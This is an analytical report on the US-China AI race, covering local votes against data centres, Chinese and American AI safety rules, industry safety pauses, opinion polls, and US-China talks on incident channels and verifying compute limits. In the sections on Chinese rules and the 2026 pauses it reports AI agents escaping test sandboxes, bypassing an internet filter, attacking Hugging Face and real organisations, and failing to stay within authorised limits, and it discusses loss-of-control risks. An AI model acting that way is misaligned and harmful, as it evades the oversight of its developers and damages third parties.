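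Even if Beijing is pleased, as Trump claims, that would not show that China caused the opposition to data centres. There is little evidence that it did beyond the little-read posts from ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned in June. Republicans have produced no evidence of Chinese influence that could explain opposition from three-quarters of the public. People complain about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland, in cities as well as in the countryside. Keith Durkin, who runs a polling institute at Ohio Northern University, found hardly any difference between urban and rural residents in Ohio, where 55% opposed data centres in their own communities.

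On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed limits in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers counted a few more measures. Ohio alone had 21. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that some Ohio towns banned data centres outright and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt limit still keeps out the sites that matter for frontier models, which can be 40 times as large. Other towns approved only a pause, in some cases for 180 days.

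Across all the measures, 77% of voters wanted restrictions. But only about 266,000 people voted, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Opponents had therefore chosen many of the places that voted. National polls are better evidence of what Americans think, and they point the same way. Capital B also cited an opposition group's estimate that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

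Candidates who attacked data centres did well too. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium, defeated Abbott. James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, wants to end a tax break for data centres that could cost Texas about $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). But Democrats gained almost everywhere that night, so it is hard to say how many votes the issue changed. In Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Durkin warned against reading too much into the candidates' results.

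Local bans alone are unlikely to end the United States' lead, since a developer that loses one town can usually find another. But a long statewide moratorium in Texas, which has more than 40 of the 97 gigawatts in Cleanview's count, would hold back more computing power than all the local votes combined. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, published by the advocacy group More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted six winning candidates for governor who had supported moratoriums. It is not clear how many will impose one, or for how long, once they have to weigh the lost investment.

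Burgum's approach makes this opposition worse. People living beside a data centre with its own gas plant get noise and dirty air, and people elsewhere worry about their electricity bills. To protect households from higher bills, the administration relies on a voluntary pledge by companies not to pass on their costs. Rules that made companies pay for their own power and keep it clean would add to the cost of each site, but might also let companies build more of them. In September Oracle warned the developer of one of its planned data centres, in New Mexico, that the site might miss its 2028 opening because of regulatory setbacks and local opposition.

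## Whether safety rules would cost the lead

China's national government has imposed more binding rules on AI than Washington has, although opponents of AI safety laws often argue that such laws would restrict American companies while Chinese companies carried on freely. Trump put the argument bluntly when he said that China "has no guardrails." Most of China's rules concern what AI produces and how people use it. Chinese officials have only recently begun to write rules for the dangers that worry American safety advocates, such as help with weapons or loss of human control.

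### What China requires

Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to pass a security assessment and register its service. The rules do not cover AI used only for research or internally. Regulators mainly check that a model's answers are lawful and consistent with the Party's values. Abiri cites a count of 346 registered services by March 2025.

Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months in 2023. Once they had standardised the paperwork, they approved most leading models within weeks. Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, usually with both a visible notice and a marker hidden in the file.

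The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. According to *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, providers must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They must step in when a user seems to be in danger, and children under 14 need a parent's consent. After two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to take a break. Work assistants, customer service and scientific research are exempt.

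Fines run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a Turkish report that relays Bloomberg. The top fine is less than $30,000, a trivial sum for a company like Alibaba, but regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or shut it down. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) noted that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had recently suspended the AI agent features of their chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. The rules therefore seem to have led Chinese companies to withdraw some products. They probably did little to slow progress on frontier models, since they don't restrict coding or research.

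### Chinese rules on loss of control

In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. It requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users to keep the final say over its decisions. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in the Tribune, reported that China had also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Unlike Amodei, Beijing has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

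In September China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, went further. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is already showing signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that this might outrun people's ability to predict and control it. The framework includes a scheme for grading risks and a separate one for managing agents. But it is guidance, and it makes promoting innovation the first priority.

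A binding law may follow. On 3 November an official at China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up legislation to cover AI models from development to use, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency also promised transition periods and "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under looser rules, so it is trying to limit the cost to Chinese industry.

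Chinese models still show why such rules might be needed, because even a government that polices political content very strictly can leave dangerous abilities in a model. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reported that Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi models after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. In August Kimi K3 got around the sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute was using to test it, according to researchers cited by The Tribune.

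Beijing is also willing to restrict technologies in which China is strong, so Chinese officials evidently don't expect every rule to lose them a lead. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its list of export controls, with 14 banned outright and 26 needing a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that exporters had to register all 40 immediately, before the list became final, and that it was unclear what would count as exporting a model. In December Chinese officials proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that would stop them from encouraging emotional dependence. China had made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

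### How American and European laws compare

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois has adopted a frontier law too. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties on developers of all general-purpose models and extra ones on developers of the most powerful models.

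| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI (2023) | Services open to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration | Content |
| China, labelling (2025) | Services that generate or spread AI content | Visible and hidden labels | Content |
| China, human-like AI (2026) | Companions and emotional-support services | Safety assessment, reminders, protection of children | Content and users' wellbeing |
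| California (2026) | The largest frontier developers | Published safety plan; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Dangerous capabilities |
| New York (2027) | The largest frontier developers | Published safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours | Dangerous capabilities |
| EU, general-purpose models (2025) | All developers that offer models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Documentation and a copyright policy for all; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most powerful | Both |

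The laws are hard to rank because they restrict different things. A Chinese company needs the regulator's approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public, while a company in California can release a model whenever it chooses, as long as it publishes the required documents. But California's law deals directly with models that might help someone kill many people, and China's binding rules mostly do not. The claim that China has no guardrails is therefore false, though China has not yet passed a law on catastrophic risks like California's.

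### What compliance takes

Safety rules can use up a developer's money, staff, or time, but only the loss of staff or time is likely to affect the American lead. If a company employed 200 people on compliance at $500,000 each, it would spend $100 million a year, about an eighth of 1% of what Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure and other investment in 2025. The same expense would equal a fifth of revenue at a company earning $500 million, which is a good reason to exempt smaller developers. Even for Microsoft, the dollar figure doesn't capture the whole burden, because some of those 200 people might otherwise have done research, and safety tests use chips.

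How much a safety rule would shorten the lead depends on which step it delays. Publishing a safety plan need not delay a release, since a company can write it while the model is training. A mandatory 30-day review before release would take about a month off a six-to-nine-month lead in publicly released models. It would slow development less, because researchers could keep using the finished model to build the next one. A cap on training would slow the development of frontier models directly and could shorten the lead the most.

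American companies released new frontier models every few weeks in 2026, the first year of California's law. The law may have delayed some releases, but not by enough to interrupt them.

The lack of a federal safety law has also caused delay. When the Commerce Department became worried about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, it used an export order, and Anthropic had to switch Fable off for 18 days. Under a law with a published procedure, the company might have known in advance what the government would test and how to meet its requirements.

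### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work for safety reasons. These pauses are the closest thing to an experiment in slowing down, though a poor one.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, says that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, stayed on hold until 28 August.

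Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post on its alignment and security work, the company said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. An agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned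 for October, because internal tests showed it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. By 20 November OpenAI was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, so it must have resumed at least some of this work within eight weeks.

Chinese models halved their gap with American models on the old Artificial Analysis index between April and late October. But the rebuilt index showed a much wider gap, which kept growing after OpenAI's pauses. On Arena, the gap was the same in late November as in March.

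None of this settles whether slowing down costs the lead:

- The pauses were partial, and other American companies kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week that OpenAI stopped most of its work with tools.
- A training delay may not show in public rankings for months.
- Chinese developers were losing access to American models' reasoning in October and to rented chips in November, which could hide any gain they made from the pauses.
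- The effect may be too small to see. Two weeks is between 5% and 8% of a lag of six to nine months, and a single estimate of that lag can be wrong by a month or more.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for a few weeks without obvious disaster for its position. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of taking the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

### Abiri's case against deregulation

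Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing and asks whether dropping safety rules would make the winner more secure. He rejects the three claims he thinks this depends on: that the extra speed would produce a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first would bring more security than hasty development takes away.

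Abiri notes that the best American model's lead on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. He adds that matching GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. He argues that if rivals catch up in months, a country is accepting permanent risks for a temporary advantage.

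Arena's percentages mean little, but the larger problem is that Abiri treats the spread of an ability to rivals as the loss of the American lead. By the time a rival matches one American model, American companies have usually built a better one. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, so the lead has been short but persistent. People who expect recursive self-improvement can add that the lead may grow. Their argument is a good reason to reject rules that delay companies by many months, but not rules that delay them by a few days.

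On whether rules slow companies down, Abiri relies on examples from other industries. The US drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Financial firms in a British regulatory sandbox were authorised 40% faster than usual and later attracted 6.6 times as much investment as firms outside it. After adopting common standards, IBM cleared outside data for use in 58% less time.

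These examples show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that regulation is faster than no regulation. American AI developers face no compulsory review before release, and a review lasting 9.9 months would use up the whole American lead. The sandbox firms may have been more promising to begin with, and IBM was following industry standards rather than a safety law. Abiri also presents as evidence about AI a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but they were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

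Abiri's most relevant example is the six-month delay of ERNIE Bot, which he cites to show that China is not a "wild west". It does show that, but it also shows that a government can delay a leading model by six months. Abiri grants that badly designed rules do harm, noting that America's post-2008 banking law raised costs by over $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He sensibly concludes that the design of rules matters more than their existence, but this also means that opponents can fairly ask to see the design first.

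Abiri argues that deregulating AI makes people less safe on every timescale. Without labelling or liability rules, cheap AI helps hostile governments spread lies. Within a few years, better models could help more people make biological weapons. After that, companies racing to build AGI could lose control of it.

One argument is that democracies must build AGI first so that it reflects their values. Abiri replies that rivals would soon steal or copy it, and could strip out its safeguards. As evidence, he writes that Llama 3's weights leaked within days, but the article he cites is about the original LLaMA in 2023, and Meta released Llama 3's weights deliberately. His argument still holds despite the mistake, because a stolen model would carry few of its maker's values to its new owner.

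Another argument against safety rules is that researchers can only learn to make advanced AI safe by working on the most advanced models. Abiri answers that companies already have full access to their models and still can't stop them from deceiving people or gaming tests. He thinks they lack theory. He also notes that biologists paused some genetic engineering, agreed on containment rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, and then carried on productively. But those biologists were not racing a hostile government for a decisive weapon. Staged testing would still let safety researchers study new models, so this argument is stronger against a ban on training than against an audit.

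The last argument is that a leader's advantages compound, while anyone can use its safety research. A country that slows down to do that research would lose some of its lead and help its rivals. Abiri replies that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave the countries that followed them lasting advantages, but he offers little evidence of what they gained. A better answer is that the United States benefits when Chinese developers use American safety methods, since an accident in a Chinese model could harm Americans too.

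### Accidents and stolen models

Abiri's stronger point is that poor security could hurt the leader more than rules do. In 2023 a hacker stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal discussions. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, China steals the weights of a leading American model and both countries then race harder. A rival that stole the best model would not have to spend months catching up to it.

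As a rough calculation, suppose the American lead is seven months and stealing a leading model's weights would only halve it, because the thief would still lack the chips and experience to build the next model. If a security rule delayed American models by two weeks, or about half a month, it would have to cut the chance of such a theft by about 14 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 3.5) to make up for the delay, considering its effect on the lead alone. A rule that just required companies to store their weights more carefully might cause no delay.

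Accidents also slow development. OpenAI lost at least two weeks of some training because of the attack on Hugging Face, and later lost a planned release because of failures to control its agents. California's reporting duties seem unlikely to have set the company back as much.

But rules help the leader only if they prevent accidents. California's law was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and its requirement to publish a plan did not prevent the attack. Outside audits or compulsory tests of the isolated environments where agents train might do better, though nobody has shown how often they would catch such a failure in time.

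### What Americans choose

Polls so far suggest that most Americans would accept safety rules even if the United States lost its lead as a result, though the answers depend on how the question is worded. Polls can't show whether the rules would have that effect.

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey that asked whether the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", "even if it means ...", or put speed first, "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security". Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the NSCAI, so it had no obvious reason to want this answer.

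Neither option mentioned China, and few people dislike "safety" in the abstract. Respondents had to choose one option, but many Americans want both safety and a lead in AI. In the same poll, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

In a poll from about the middle of 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, asked voters to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach", which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" in order "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach. The wording favours caution, because it gives the careful approach a national security benefit and mentions none of its drawbacks.

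America's New Majority Project ran the more useful test because it asked voters its question both before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%, a large effect for a single prompt, but half of voters still preferred limits.

In April 2026, a newer poll asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off between stricter AI rules and the lead over China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that a majority wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, and that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. It gave neither the percentages nor the exact question, so the result is hard to compare with other polls. In an earlier poll by the same firm, most voters also wanted to slow China's development of AI, which is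 close to Amodei's position.

Americans' preference for safety doesn't seem to come from a belief that the United States is ahead. In June 2026, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). In the same survey, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Pew did not ask how much safety people would give up for that leadership.

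## Whether Washington and Beijing can limit the race by agreement

Neither country's safety rules can stop a company in the other from losing control of a model. Supporters of the fourth position on the race think this shared danger gives both governments a reason to limit the race together. Amodei also wants such agreements, as far as democracies can verify them. By early December 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year. They had agreed that their governments would warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they had not agreed to slow any AI development.

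### Three dangers of racing

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung make the fullest case for this position in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper. They argue that by racing to superintelligence, the United States would risk losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of AI.

They argue that at most one country can win the race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. But a country can also lose by standing still, so this argument is persuasive only when combined with their claim that China isn't yet racing and that American urgency could push it to start.

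Rendall and colleagues argue that faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and that a country that is falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could expect to win the same war. A government might also fear that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts, but the fear alone could make leaders quicker to strike. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a war just to stop the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons and many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the risk would rise if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

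The third danger is that nobody controls the winner's AI. A race rewards the less careful developer, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It also makes governments more secretive and joint safety research harder. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Eric Schmidt, who as chair of the NSCAI told Americans in 2021 that they must win, later co-wrote a warning that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

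Only the third danger, loss of control, gives the two governments nearly identical interests, because a superintelligent system that escaped Chinese control could kill Americans too. Rendall and colleagues therefore put more faith in shared safety research than in limits on development. They note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They are less confident about a moratorium, since better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Their case is much weaker if loss of control is very unlikely.

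A July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for tools to pace AI development internationally. This is a more modest request than a moratorium, and the tools would have to come first, because governments can't enforce a limit on the pace of development if they can't measure that pace.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and around then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that he wanted to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then spread them to the world. These remarks were an odd way to invite a rival to negotiate, though they may have been meant for Americans.

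On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for the next summit. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that they discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. Four days later, hours before he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

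The summit still produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, both announced by the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

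Bessent gave the most detailed American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

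The leaders met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen, three days after the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips. Trump told the summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, and Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Afterwards Bessent announced an agreement, which he considered a major achievement, that humans would always take part in military decisions that use AI.

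It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How the two accounts differ

Washington and Beijing describe these agreements differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which covers the New York talks, includes only one sentence about AI and does not mention an incident channel.

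The difference matters most for the military pledge. Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the first statement clearly covers a drone choosing a target. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the ministry named no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation.

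In November 2024, Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The pledge Bessent described covers far more, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Until Beijing confirms the wording, it is safer to treat the pledge as a shared attitude than as a rule.

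Xi sounds more worried about safety than Trump does. At the White House in September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump's claim that Beijing wanted to leave AI where it was could still be true, because a government can want humans to control AI without wanting anyone to build it more slowly.

### Why Beijing won't slow down

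Beijing has given no sign that it would agree to slow AI development. The state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's call to pace it, and China's own policies put innovation and adoption first. Neither government's public account of the summits includes an offer to slow development.

The terms each country would accept depend partly on which one is ahead. If both stopped today, China would stay behind in models and chips, which Chinese leaders could reasonably see as a permanent American victory. A cap on the size of training runs would suit them better. If the largest American run used ten times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, a cap at the American level would let Chinese companies keep increasing the size of their runs for years before it affected them. A cap at the Chinese level would force American companies to cut back at once.

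Naval powers faced the same problem after the First World War. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An unequal limit can hold for a decade, but only if the weaker side wants something else from the deal.

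Beijing most wants chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said after the Shenzhen meeting that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. So in return for a real limit on AI development, the United States might have to give China access to chips, which would let it develop AI faster.

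### Modest measures and real limits

Most of what the governments have discussed would not slow anyone down, and it needs much less trust than a limit would.

| Measure | What each side must reveal | Can the other side check? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That something has gone wrong | Partly, if the incident crosses a border | Agreed, but "incident" has no public definition |
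| Exchanging testing methods | How it tests models | It has little need to | Bessent expects it |
| Humans in major military decisions | Nothing so far | Hardly | Announced by Bessent; vaguer in the Chinese account |
| Limits on large training runs | Chips, data centres and schedules | Only through intrusive inspection | Not announced by either government |

Incident alerts could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack by the other. If a swarm of American agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the American government was behind it. A prompt warning would make that less likely, but the Americans might not know in time to send one. The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's report on it shows that the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

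A channel also fails if nobody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis. Officials who exchange testing methods every few months would at least know whom to call.

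### What inspectors would count

A limit on development is harder because each side would need to know that the other was obeying it. Inspectors could count chips or large training runs, or measure electricity use.

To verify an agreement, inspectors could start at the small number of factories that make advanced chips and follow each chip to a data centre. China could hide smuggled chips and the output of its own factories, and either country could hide chips in military sites. Chips that transmit their location would help, but in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and "backdoors" in the H20. Inspectors would also need access to factories in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise.

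California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second at the precision often used for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one such run would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about a month. With cooling, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, and satellites can easily see the substations and cooling equipment at a site that size. But a large aluminium smelter uses more power, and a data centre training a model looks much the same from above as one running models for customers. A developer could also split the work among ten smaller sites, though training would take longer.

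**Training runs.** Inspectors inside a data centre might recognise traditional training, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning might be harder to recognise, because much of it consists of producing answers, as a model does for its customers. The threshold would also go out of date. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years and draw less than 20 megawatts.

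Inspectors can't count finished models from satellite images, as they can missile silos. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single 3-terabyte disk. American companies could also keep their best models secret, since they already have them for months before release.

Imperfect verification can be enough, however, if it catches cheating before the cheater gains much. A country that hid 20,000 H100s would need about five months to finish a run of 10²⁶ calculations, so inspectors who usually found such a site within three months would make cheating unlikely to succeed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea, with limits on uranium enrichment meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

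### How earlier treaties handled it

Cold War negotiators usually limited activities that each side could observe. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, after the two sides failed to agree on how many inspections to allow each year.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had, because satellites could count silos and submarines. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But they did not limit warheads, and both countries went on putting several on each missile. A cap on chips could fail in the same way if developers got more out of each chip.

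A 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles allowed closer inspection. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors could watch a chip factory in the same way. Data centres are harder to inspect, because an inspector who can see what a model is doing may be able to steal it. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should record occasional fingerprints of a model as it trains, so that inspectors could later check the developer's account of the run. No two governments have yet relied on such a system.

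### Whether talks would favour China

Sceptics think negotiating would help China catch up. Some worry that exchanging tests would teach Chinese developers how American companies find and bring out their models' abilities. This is a fair objection to sharing the tests themselves, especially for biological weapons, but sharing a general method for running a test would reveal much less. American officials also have a direct interest in better Chinese testing, since anyone can download many Chinese models.

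The stronger objection is that if both countries held back their frontier models for two years, American companies would give up progress while China reduced its largest disadvantage, its supply of advanced chips. Chinese factories are trying to produce many more of them. The United States could keep its controls on chipmaking equipment during the slowdown, but Beijing would then have less reason to agree to it.

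A second group of sceptics expects any limit to bind only the United States, whose companies face scrutiny from journalists, courts and whistleblowers. If the limit were a level of ability, it would at first bind only American companies for a simpler reason: they would reach it first, and Chinese companies would be free to catch up for another six to nine months. After that it would bind both, if China kept to it. AsiaOne reported that Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By accepting such a limit, the United States would give up that defence in exchange for China's promise to comply.

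However, the Chinese government would have less trouble than the American government in making its companies obey an agreement. It has already held back Baidu's chatbot, whereas Congress has yet to pass a safety law for frontier models. Beijing also has grounds to doubt American promises. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. His administration has also reversed its own chip rules several times since 2025. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate's votes, and the next president could drop anything less formal.
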